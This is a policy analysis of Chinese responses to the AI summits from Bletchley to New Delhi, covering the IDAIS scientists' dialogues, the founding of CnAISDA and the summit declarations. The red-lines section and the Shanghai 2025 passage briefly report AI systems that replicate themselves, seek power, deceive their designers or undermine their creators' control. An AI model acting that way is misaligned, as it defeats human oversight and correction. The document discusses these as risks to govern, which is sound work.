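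Mok was using a private company's product as evidence for government policy. But its release changed what Chinese commentators could plausibly claim. At Bletchley, Wu had asked others to keep AI open, and critics at home had feared that the leading countries would exclude everyone else. In Paris, Chinese newspapers could say that the effort to exclude others had failed and that China was giving the technology away.

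### From "safety" to "action"

The name of the Paris meeting signalled a change of purpose. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* described a move from the earlier summits' exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. China Daily's Chinese-language explainer *人工智能行动峰会 the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) presented the new theme as part of a continuing series, listing Paris as the next important summit after those in Britain and South Korea. It explained "action" in terms of sustainable development, including the use of AI against climate change.

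Chinese scholars quoted that week did not debate the change of name. Their preferences have to be inferred from what they asked for.

Shen Yi was closest to welcoming the new emphasis. He wanted AI to become a core source of "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology, and wanted countries to share the resulting wealth more fairly. The dangers he discussed were unemployment, inequality and "new technological and power oligarchs". Zhang Linghan likewise focused on developing countries and fair treatment for Chinese technology. For both, a summit about development could address problems that one about frontier models would leave out.

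Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, told Xinhua that development and security were complementary. "The reason we emphasize safety is to create a better environment for development," he said. On this view, the change of theme is no great loss, but safety becomes a means to development. The SIIS researchers had put development first in much the same way before Bletchley. Shen's view gives little guidance when safety and development conflict, for instance when a developer must decide whether to delay a model for further tests.

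Xie Minxi of Concordia AI (Anyuan AI in Xinhua's report) was more willing to discuss a conflict between openness and security. He thought open-source models allowed outsiders to inspect them and let each region adapt AI to its needs, but he warned that balancing those two goals remained a worldwide problem. Xinhua printed the warning a few lines before its praise for DeepSeek.

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, kept to the summits' earlier subject, speaking in a side-event session on the science of AI safety (Tsinghua CISS). *Paris AI Summit* (ap Dafydd, 2025) reports that Zeng Yi, who had taken part at Bletchley, was also in Paris to discuss how fast some technology companies were developing AI. Both evidently thought that the dangers still needed discussion, though neither is on record there as regretting the new theme.

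The clearest regret in the Chinese coverage came from Dario Amodei, the American head of the AI company Anthropic, whom CGTN quoted calling the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted more urgency because the technology was moving so quickly. CGTN placed the quotation in an article about the refusal to sign, where readers could mistake his criticism of the summit for criticism of Washington.

*China Daily* also took the dangers more seriously than some state media had in 2023. Its editorial *AI needs global consensus on its governance* (2025) argued that the abuse of AI was no longer just a fear from science fiction. After Bletchley, *Beijing Review* had used science fiction to dismiss the idea of rebellious AI, though that was a different danger from people abusing the technology.

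Even CnAISDA, China's new counterpart to foreign safety institutes, followed the summit's emphasis. The theme of its official side event was "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The programme also covered Chinese governance measures, so the theme may understate the attention given to safety.

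These comments come from universities, a former diplomat and a private organisation, so they don't show what researchers at the state institutes SIIS, CICIR and CASS thought of the change.

### Where the complaint about exclusion went

Chinese commentators had little reason to call the Paris summit exclusive. China had been missing from the group photograph at Bletchley, but Zhang stood among the heads of state and government in the Paris photograph, which Xinhua, CGTN, *China Daily* and Newsgd published. President Emmanuel Macron received Zhang and, according to Xinhua, thanked Xi for sending a special representative.

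The foreign ministry was still using its usual language about closed groups. On 17 February, five days after his briefing on Paris, Guo accused "relevant countries" of putting together "small circles" to interfere in China's affairs (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes relevant countries' attempts to interfere in China's internal affairs* (2025)). He was responding to a joint statement by the United States, Japan and South Korea at Munich. That statement was not about AI, but the ministry could have applied the same phrase to the AI summit.

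Scholars and former officials directed a related complaint at Washington. Shen Yi blamed hegemony for blocking cooperation. Fu Ying wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that "some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms". She did not name the United States in that passage, but Tsinghua CISS, which reproduced it, mentions widespread pessimism about US-China cooperation on AI in its introduction. Both objected to a country obstructing joint work, whereas Qin An had complained in 2023 about allies meeting without China.

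In Paris, Chinese commentators no longer described the AI summit as an exclusive club. The ministry still accused other forums of being "small circles", and individual experts blamed Washington for damaging cooperation. The most obvious explanation is that China was treated better, which fits how *China Daily* stopped complaining once Britain had invited China to Bletchley.

The American and British refusal is another possible explanation, because without those two countries the signatories hardly looked like the Western bloc that the Tsinghua brief had warned of. Both changes happened at the same summit, so the Paris texts cannot show which mattered more. Neither change removed China's preference for making rules elsewhere. Before the summit began, Lin had already asked governments to carry out a UN agreement and come to a Chinese conference.

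## Scientists and former officials who saw the summits as a channel on frontier risk, 2023 to 2025

Chinese officials at the Paris summit said little about dangerous AI models. A group of Chinese scientists and policy experts had been discussing those dangers with Western colleagues since October 2023, and they gave the AI summits more credit than most Chinese commentators did.

Five people recur in the group. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are computer scientists at Tsinghua University, and Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, attended the Bletchley summit. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and advises the State Council. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

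### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao and Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The first dialogue took place near Oxford in October 2023. The participants released a statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. Russell's research centre, CHAI, published it in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

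The signatories, who also included Zeng, believed that AI might threaten humanity's survival within decades. They asked governments to require

- registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies
- independent audits of the developers of frontier models
- the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed agreed red lines, along with all its copies.

They wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also called for a global network of safety institutions. Seven months later, governments meeting in Seoul founded one without China.

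The Chinese version is at least as strict as the English. In English, developers "should" satisfy regulators that their most advanced models will not cross the red lines, while in Chinese they "must" (必须) prove this to obtain the regulators' approval.

#### The five red lines

Xue Lan and Fu Ying were among the 24 experts who signed the next statement, in Beijing in March 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. The signatories proposed five limits, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

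- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.
- **Power seeking.** No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No AI system should make anyone substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
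- **Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be capable of carrying out, on its own, cyberattacks that do serious financial damage or comparable harm.
- **Deception.** No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

They asked governments to start registering powerful models and large training runs immediately, and wanted developers to bear the burden of proving that a model was safe. They also proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI regulations. They did not mention the AI summits, but called for new multilateral institutions that could enforce the red lines.

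On the second day, the scientists met senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, according to the organisers' account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* treated the officials' presence as tacit official endorsement. That may be too strong, since the organisers did not name the officials, and a polite reception does not commit them to a registration system.

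#### Praise for the summits in Venice

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the group's September 2024 meeting in Venice, credited the Bletchley and Seoul summits with leading governments to set up AI safety institutes. It called these efforts "laudable" and asked governments to fund the institutes properly and keep holding summits. Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu and Zeng all signed it. It is the clearest statement of the cooperation reading by prominent Chinese figures, and it came four months after China declined to adopt the ministers' statement in Seoul.

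They also thought that the summits had not gone far enough. They proposed an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on emergency plans and report incidents to one another. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a "safety case", a detailed argument that a system is safe, which independent auditors could examine. Scientists would also develop ways for governments to check one another's claims about AI safety without relying on trust.

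The Oxford signatories used the phrase "global public good" in English, but their Chinese text had the looser *gongtong liyi* (共同利益, "common interest"). In July 2024 a paper by several Chinese institutions, with Xue as lead drafter, described AI safety as a global public good. By Venice the group's Chinese text also used the technical economics term, *quanqiu gonggong chanpin* (全球公共产品). The term implies that everyone benefits from safer AI and that countries acting alone will provide too little of it, which is a reason to hold summits.

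The signatories again suggested making market access depend on global safety standards. Two months later, Gao Longxu warned in a brief on the institutes' network, from Fu's own centre at Tsinghua, that shared standards could become a barrier to models from outside the West. The two mechanisms were nearly the same, but the scientists assumed that all the leading AI countries would help write the standards, while Gao expected Western governments to write them. Someone could therefore support the scientists' plan and still distrust a network that had left China out.

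#### Shanghai and London

The statement from the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025 was more urgent than earlier ones, which had mostly treated loss of control as a future danger. Its signatories, including Yao, Xue and Fu, wrote that some existing systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. According to the organisers, they asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and for an international body to coordinate the checks.

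In April 2026 the group met in London and focused on attacks that people might carry out with AI. According to Tsinghua IIIS, the signatories predicted that groups with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. Governments that distrust each other may find it easier to cooperate against criminals and terrorists than to accept limits on their own companies' models.

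The published summaries of these two statements do not mention the AI summits. The scientists still wanted international action, but the summaries do not show whether they still saw the summits as the way to get it.

### How CnAISDA came about

The same people built CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is the fullest account of its origins. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

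Singer and colleagues trace the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced the first two such institutes. Chinese experts who worried about frontier AI saw a chance for more formal cooperation and wanted a Chinese counterpart. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. The following month, the party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety, which some people took as encouragement.

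Several groups then competed for the role. Institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the UN with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA uses today. So at least one of CnAISDA's leaders had settled on a name and a form five months before its launch in Paris.

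#### The argument from foreign institutes

The founders set out their main argument in a text they circulated at the launch, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. They noted that intergovernmental summits had shown countries' willingness to cooperate and that many countries already had safety institutes, and argued that it was essential to "seize this opportunity". Much of the text's wording comes from the scientists' dialogues.

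| Dialogue | The scientists' wording, 2024 | CnAISDA's wording, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Venice | Cooperation is "achievable despite geopolitical tensions" | Countries show "strong willingness toward cooperation" despite "geopolitical tensions" |
| Venice | Institutes "advance testing, research and standards-setting" | Institutes "accelerate evaluation, research, and standard setting" |
| Venice | "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" | "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" |
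| Beijing | Governments need "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" | Countries should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" |

A body with government support adopted as its platform ideas that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on in private meetings. Its founders kept the reference to risks that could be "catastrophic or existential", which also appears in the Chinese text.

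But the Chinese version differs from the English in two places. The English version calls for early-warning thresholds for dangerous systems, while the Chinese calls only for early warning. In the English version, countries want to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", but in the Chinese it is "AI development and safety governance" (人工智能发展和安全治理). The organisation's name also puts "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

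There is less direct evidence of what the founders told officials in private. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions. If so, the founders' best argument at home was that other countries had institutes and China needed one too, and the danger of the models was a weaker argument.

#### Why it is a network

CnAISDA brings together existing institutions, among them

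- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number it uses
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two state-backed research labs
- CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank
- CCID, another body under the industry ministry, which mostly works on industrial development.

Singer and colleagues were surprised to find CCID there, because it had played little part in international AI policy. They suggest it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

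With a network, the government did not have to choose between the groups that had competed for the role, and it could still give regulatory powers to another body later. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so China would not look unusual for doing the same.

This arrangement leaves CnAISDA with little capacity of its own. Some of its members test models, but the association does not. In June 2025 it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and about £50 million a year.

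Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as a sign that China will discuss frontier AI outside the UN. That is true in practice, since CnAISDA was launched at a summit that France had called. But in its founding text, the UN is still the "central platform" and the safety institutes have a supporting role. The 15 Chinese institutions that reported on AI governance in November 2024 had similarly ranked research networks below the UN.

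#### What it has done since

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes CnAISDA's first major public event after Paris, a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. None of the conference's main sessions had focused on safety before. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's economic planning agency, said there that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed until then.

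Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned the session that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The warning was more specific than anything in the official summaries of Zhang Guoqing's Paris speech.

In April 2026 CnAISDA's website described AI governance as vital to humanity's future and as needing every country's attention, which is close to the wording of the Global AI Governance Initiative's preamble. The founders' text from Paris is much better evidence of what they think, because little of it merely repeats official policy.

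### Fu Ying's argument in Paris

Fu Ying became CnAISDA's public champion, although its website does not list her. She set out her argument in the *South China Morning Post* on 12 February 2025, just after the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues summarise the article.

She said that CnAISDA had government support. She worried about both AI already in use and future systems, but admitted that few people saw "much promise" in scientific collaboration while geopolitical tensions lasted. She therefore said the leading AI powers should separate work on catastrophic risks from their other disputes, as the Venice signatories had asked five months earlier.

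Fu also defended open-source AI, disagreeing with Bengio, her fellow signatory in Beijing and Venice. He had warned that releasing ever more powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open models might be easier to misuse, but thought their transparency made problems easier to find.

This is the least convincing part of her case. Openness helps outsiders find faults, but once a developer has released a model, nobody can recall every copy. In Beijing she had signed a statement calling for governments to be able to stop the distribution of dangerous models, and her article, at least as summarised, does not explain how they could stop the distribution of an open model. Many of the leading open-source developers are Chinese, so the argument also suited her country's companies.

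Fu's article and the foreign ministry's briefings that week gave very different accounts of why the Paris summit mattered. The ministry told reporters about praise for China, while Fu wanted governments to use the opportunity to work together on catastrophic risks.

### MIRI's collection of promising signals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, has collected many such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The July 2026 edition begins with Xi Jinping, who told the World AI Conference that month that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". It also quotes ministers, diplomats and scientists, including Yao, Zeng and Xue.

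Xi's words carry far more authority than anything the scientists signed. He repeated a concern they had raised in 2023, but the speech does not prove that he got it from them.

MIRI says it gathered statements that demonstrate a desire to coordinate. This excluded statements against coordination, so the collection cannot show how common the desire is. It also contains small errors, such as dating CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, the month of the Carnegie study, instead of February.

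The bigger problem for the cooperation reading is that only one item in the collection comes from the AI summits: the Bletchley Declaration, which is a joint text. The Chinese leaders quoted were speaking at Davos or in Shanghai, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang specifically wanted countries to discuss rules within the UN framework. The collection is good evidence that Chinese leaders want international work on AI risk, but weak evidence that they think the summits are the place for it.

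Even Xue Lan has been partly critical, saying in April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be".

### How many people share the concern

One objection to the cooperation reading is that it depends on a handful of people. Yao, Xue and Fu signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, and all three work at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues accept that CnAISDA represents a minority position in a policy community concerned mostly with development and competitiveness.

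But others have also raised concerns. In June 2024 the head of the start-up Baichuan compared advanced AI to nuclear bombs and said it could lead to human extinction. In July 2025 Zheng Nanning, a senior scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that systems that run their own training could escape human control. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public remarks by him on frontier safety. His warning suggests that at least one person with access to the top leadership shared the worry.

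Concordia AI has also counted the sessions on AI safety and governance at three conferences with government backing.

| Conference | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Conference | 10 of 133 | 15 of 107 | 16 of more than 100 |
| World Internet Conference | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 | No figure |
| Zhongguancun Forum | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | No figure |

At the World AI Conference, the share rose from about 8 per cent to 14 per cent in a year, then changed little. This is some evidence against the claim that only a few people at Tsinghua care, but the counting method limits what anyone can conclude.

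Concordia AI classified the sessions by keywords in their titles, including "law", "ethics" and "governance" as well as "safety". A session on AI and copyright law could therefore count, while one where speakers discussed loss of control would not if its title had none of the keywords. The 2024 Zhongguancun Forum scored zero, although two of its sessions included some discussion of safety. The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so a session with the word in its title may be about data security or censorship.

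Concordia AI has a stake in the subject too. It hosted its own session at the World AI Conference in both 2024 and 2025, which added to the total. Its 2024 review of expert opinion covered only experts who had expressed concern about frontier risks, though Concordia AI acknowledged that others disagreed. Readers therefore can't use the review to estimate what share of Chinese experts are worried.

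### Whether the scientists are speaking to foreigners

Logogram rejects another suspicion, that Chinese experts talk about AI risk to reassure the West while China carries on regardless. Its reason is that most of the essay's sources were meant for Chinese audiences. Some are also older than the summits. Huang Tiejun, who now chairs BAAI, wrote about machines surpassing the human brain in 2015, and was unsure whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2022 Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, said that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary.

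The essay covers three scientists, chosen partly because they were outspoken. Their cases show that some Chinese scientists were worried before foreigners were listening, but not that most are worried.

The suspicion fits CnAISDA better, since its main job is to represent China abroad and its website was apparently available only in English in June 2025. But its founders may still mean what they say, as Yao and Zeng had been warning about extreme risks long before it existed.

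### What the words have cost

If anyone in China has spent money, changed a rule or accepted a limit because of frontier risk, that is better evidence that the country takes the risk seriously than declarations signed by its scientists. A government gives up little by letting scientists sign.

Some researchers have spent time and money on frontier AI safety. Concordia AI counted about 18 Chinese papers a month on the subject in 2024, up from about seven in 2023, although AI research as a whole was growing too. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks, along with tests of 18 leading models. Logogram credits the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, with committing resources to match his statements, but finds no similar effort at BAAI. Singer and colleagues judge BAAI more favorably, listing it among the CnAISDA members that have done substantial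 work on testing.

The party has also put AI safety into documents that officials have to take seriously. At the Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that sets domestic policy for several years, the Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". It listed this goal alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. In a study guide for its members, the party said that development must not come at the expense of safety. Given that audience, the statement is unlikely to have been meant to impress foreigners.

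The plenum's decision did not specify the dangers it referred to. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, none of which is unique to frontier AI. The Politburo was more specific in April 2025, when it held a study session on AI and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

Regulation had changed much less. By the end of 2024 companies had registered 302 generative AI systems with the government, after tests mainly for political content, discrimination and similar domestic concerns. A standards committee had mentioned deception and self-replication as long-term risks in its February 2024 guidance on those tests, but dropped the passage from a later draft. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's international work had not yet led to rigorous safety testing of Chinese frontier models.

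Voluntary promises by companies are the clearest case of a summit affecting practice in China. At the Seoul summit, Zhipu AI joined foreign companies in promising to set risk thresholds for their models. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit. A Chinese industry alliance drew up a domestic version in December 2024, and 17 companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

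CnAISDA released a revised version at its Shanghai session in July 2025. By then there were 22 signatories, who now also promised to join international dialogues on AI safety and to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. But the new text did not define the frontier risks that companies were supposed to prevent, and the companies still published only fairly general information about their own safety practices.

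## New Delhi, February 2026: a summit on China's themes with a rival as host

The Shanghai conference of July 2025, where CnAISDA held its first major public session, also gave Chinese officials a standard for judging other international AI meetings. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference on 26 July, and the organisers published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Both were largely about spreading AI to more countries. Seven months later, India held the next AI summit on much the same theme. China, whose diplomats claim to speak for developing countries, attended this meeting about them as a guest.

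### Li Qiang's speech and the Action Plan

Li told the conference that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a handful of states and firms unless governments agreed on how to govern it, according to Sobhan's *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025) for the German broadcaster DW. Bloomberg's *China Premier Warns of AI ‘Monopoly’ as US Effort Quickens* (2025) noted that he named no country. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) omitted the warning and concentrated on what China was offering. Li said that China would share its experience and products, especially with the Global South, and that AI must remain a tool under human control. He also proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation.

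Li's phrase "exclusive game" was about who would own the technology. The older complaint about exclusive groups, which Qin An made during the Bletchley summit, was about governments meeting without China. A host can address Qin's complaint by opening the meeting to more countries. Addressing Li's would require poorer countries to have computing power, models and skilled people, which a seat at a summit doesn't provide.

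China's 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) does not use the word "monopoly" or repeat the 2023 Initiative's criticism of exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures. The nearest thing to a complaint is a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The plan also calls on governments to "assist the Global South in truly accessing and utilizing AI". Leading AI countries should build infrastructure with developing countries, open joint laboratories, train people and compile datasets.

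The plan also encourages leading countries to build platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments. In the 2024 brief that forecast a closed Western bloc, Gao Longxu expected something similar from the network of safety institutes. The plan presents mutual recognition as a way to help developing countries, but whether it helps or excludes them depends on which countries belong to the arrangement.

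The plan treats the UN as the "main channel" for global digital governance and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It also encourages think tanks and international forums to create platforms for exchange. A summit in New Delhi could easily count as one of those forums, as long as it did not try to replace the UN. On safety, the plan calls for risk testing, emergency responses and shared information about threats. None of these provisions obliges any government, including China's, to act.

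Researchers at the Fudan University Center for Global AI Innovation Governance later described the plan's purpose much as Li had. They wrote that China was helping to turn AI from a competitive resource held by a few countries and companies into a development tool that more countries could use. They also wanted cooperation with poorer countries to move from exporting technology to building capacity together, to avoid creating a new kind of dependence.

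### Why India invited China

India announced in December 2025 that it had formally invited China to the summit, and Global Times asked two analysts about the invitation before Beijing had replied. Zhu Rongsheng, of the AI Insight Think Tank, said India wanted more diplomatic influence and a stronger international voice, and could raise its standing by hosting both China and the United States. In his view, India hoped to join the core of global AI governance as a neutral power between the two.

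Zhu said another reason was that India needed partners abroad, because it was severely short of computing power and American export restrictions had made the shortage worse. He also saw the invitation as a sign that India wanted better relations with China after direct flights between the two countries had resumed.

Lin Minwang, the deputy director of Fudan's Center for South Asian Studies and the better-known of the two academics, did not explain the invitation. He said observers generally placed India's AI in the world's second or third tier. He credited India with a large pool of entry-level technical talent and a favourable geopolitical environment, and thought its many uses for AI and its vast datasets offered openings for cooperation with China. The Fudan institute that reposted the article describes itself as a key partner in the foreign ministry's policy research, so Lin's opinion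 may interest diplomats, though he was not speaking for them.

Neither analyst commented on India's claim to speak for the Global South, though the article quotes an Indian official, S. Krishnan, saying that the invitations had focused on developing countries. Zhu treated the summit as a way for India to raise its own status, which avoided an awkward question for a Chinese newspaper, since China also claims to speak for the Global South. No Chinese comment that openly disputes India's claim has been found.

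The Chinese business outlet Caixin Global published a more confident commentary on India's AI and the Global South by Pratik Mathur, India's consul general in Shanghai. According to PTI's *AI Impact Summit a statement of intent* (2026), Mathur called the summit a statement of India's intent to become one of the world's main builders of AI systems. Zhu had described a severe shortage of chips, but Mathur said India already had 38,000 advanced processors, well above its original target of 10,000. He also cited a Stanford index that ranked India third in the world, a more flattering position than the second or third tier in which Lin had placed it.

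Both descriptions can be true, because third place may still be a long way behind the United States and China. But they led to different views of the summit. Zhu thought India was hosting it partly because it needed help. Mathur presented it as proof of what India could already do, and told readers in eastern China that India's most important moves were in computing infrastructure, data and models.

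### Chen Jiachang's remarks and the size of the delegation

Before the summit, Indian officials expected a friendly Chinese delegation. NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy* cited officials familiar with the preparations, who said China had conveyed "full support" for India's efforts to reform multilateral institutions and address the priorities of the Global South. This is the host's account, and no Chinese statement in the same terms has been found. The expected delegation included people from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the industry ministry's CCID, both members of CnAISDA.

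Chen Jiachang, the vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the plenary session on 19 February. The fullest account of his speech comes from Tsinghua I-AIIG, which credits his ministry as its source. Chen presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and described China's achievements in AI. He said that AI brought opportunities to all countries, along with risks they had to face together. He also said that China would work with others to carry out the UN resolution on capacity building and support AI development in the Global South.

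Most of this was standard. Chen called AI a key driving force of a new technological revolution and industrial transformation, nearly the phrase used in the opening of the Action Plan and similar to one Zhang Guoqing had used in Paris. Chen's emphasis on capacity building suited India's agenda, but it had also been the official emphasis in Paris, so he may not have chosen it to please his hosts.

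The ministry's account contains no opinion of the summit and no mention of testing dangerous models or keeping them under human control. Wu Zhaohui, who held the same post as Chen, had asked for both at Bletchley. Chen may have raised them in a passage the ministry left out.

I-AIIG published it on 28 February, a week after the summit adopted the New Delhi Declaration, but it also does not mention that China endorsed the declaration. After Paris, by contrast, a foreign ministry spokesperson told reporters that signing showed China's positive attitude towards AI governance.

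The search for this report found no statement on the New Delhi summit from China's foreign ministry or Xinhua. This is weak evidence that they said nothing, because the search was small and did not cover the ministry's regular briefings. The Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February, the summit's second day, may also have reduced coverage.

Chen ranked well below Zhang, the vice premier who had gone to Paris, and at the same level as Wu, who had gone to Bletchley. Neither Chinese nor Indian sources explain the drop in rank after Paris.

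*AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the American consultancy DGA Group, also noted a "limited Chinese presence" compared with more visible American and allied delegations, and took this as a sign of growing geopolitical competition. The holiday could account for some of the difference. The consultancy also described India as wanting to shape AI as a trusted partner of the United States and other like-minded countries, which is hard to reconcile with Zhu's description of India as neutral.

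### What the Tsinghua experts did

Liang Zheng of I-AIIG was the Chinese expert in the working group on "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency". According to I-AIIG, he took part in several rounds of consultations before the summit and made recommendations on both the group's results and the final documents. No Chinese expert is known to have had a comparable part in the Bletchley text.

The group's subject limits what this proves about rule-making. Its section of the Declaration covers AI's demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources, and contains voluntary principles and a reference guide on AI infrastructure. China had a real interest in the subject, having also called for resource-saving AI and common standards for energy and water use in the Action Plan. But I-AIIG does not say what Liang recommended or whether the drafters accepted it.

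Liang therefore helped draft text on a topic that gave the great powers little to disagree about. A seat in the group on secure and trusted AI would have been a stronger test of Chinese influence, because decisions about testing models could affect which products other countries buy.

His colleague Wang Jingyu worked closer to the summits' original subject. Besides the working group meetings, he attended an official side event, "Frontier AI Safety Science Dialogue", which AI Safety Connect and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, co-hosted. He also met experts from the University of Oxford. Chinese specialists could still use the summit to discuss frontier risk with foreigners, but only outside the main programme.

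### The Declaration beside the Action Plan

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) covers seven subjects, which India called *chakras*. Several closely match points in the Action Plan.

| China's Action Plan, July 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Help the Global South gain access to AI | More affordable access to AI resources, with a voluntary charter on spreading them | Close |
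| Build capacity through training, infrastructure and joint laboratories | Training, retraining and AI literacy, with a voluntary network of scientific institutions | Close on skills, weaker on infrastructure |
| Build open-source communities and platforms | Open-source applications "where appropriate" | Partial |
| Respect national sovereignty | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" | Close |
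| Take the UN as the "main channel" | No mention of the UN | Missing |
| Test AI for risks, share information on threats and prepare for emergencies | Shared tools and benchmarks, and voluntary measures led by industry | Mostly missing |

A Chinese official could find much to approve of in the Declaration, but the overlap does not show that China shaped it. The two governments may simply have wanted the same things. India had its own reasons to want cheaper computing power and more trained workers, and it took its theme, welfare and happiness for all, from a Sanskrit principle, not from a UN resolution or Chinese diplomacy.

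The Declaration also offers less on access than the table suggests. Its endorsers mostly "take note of" voluntary projects without promising money or machines, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. GDN Online reported that the text included no concrete commitments. The Action Plan was no more binding, but it specifically asked the leading AI countries to act, whereas the New Delhi text gives them no special duty to help.

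Export controls are another gap. The Declaration favours removing "structural barriers" to research infrastructure, which Chinese officials could take as support for their complaint about chip restrictions. But the phrase could equally refer to poor internet connections or a lack of money, and the United States, which imposed the restrictions, endorsed the sentence.

#### A summit without the UN

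The endorsers wanted the summit to complement "existing international and other initiatives" but did not name any. This wording is even vaguer than the Bletchley Declaration's reference to existing international forums.

Chen's speech addressed the omission for a Chinese audience by presenting capacity building as the implementation of a UN resolution. This let him support the summit without accepting it as the main forum for AI governance. China had endorsed summit texts before without getting the UN role it wanted, so the omission was not necessarily a defeat. But the Declaration is no evidence that a summit hosted by a developing country would move rule-making to the UN.

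Like the Bletchley Declaration, the New Delhi text left open China's demand that developing countries have a larger part in governing AI. It is mostly about what those countries can gain from using the technology. But this time a developing country convened the talks and many others endorsed the result, so in practice they had some voice, though the text does not promise them one.

#### A summit with little on frontier risk

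The Declaration does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic harm. Its section on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of understanding "potential security aspects" and supports an online collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. It creates no binding duty to test a model, report an accident or stop a release.

The lack of obligations mattered less to the Chinese government than to the Chinese scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The government's Action Plan calls for testing and emergency planning but not for a treaty or the enforceable limits that the scientists had proposed. As the summits shifted from frontier safety to access, they moved closer to Beijing's official aims and further from what Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and their colleagues wanted.

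That makes New Delhi a difficult case for the cooperation reading. Officials could praise the summit for cooperation on skills and access, but the Declaration contained little for scientists who wanted to use the summits to control dangerous models.

### Ninety countries and China's place among them

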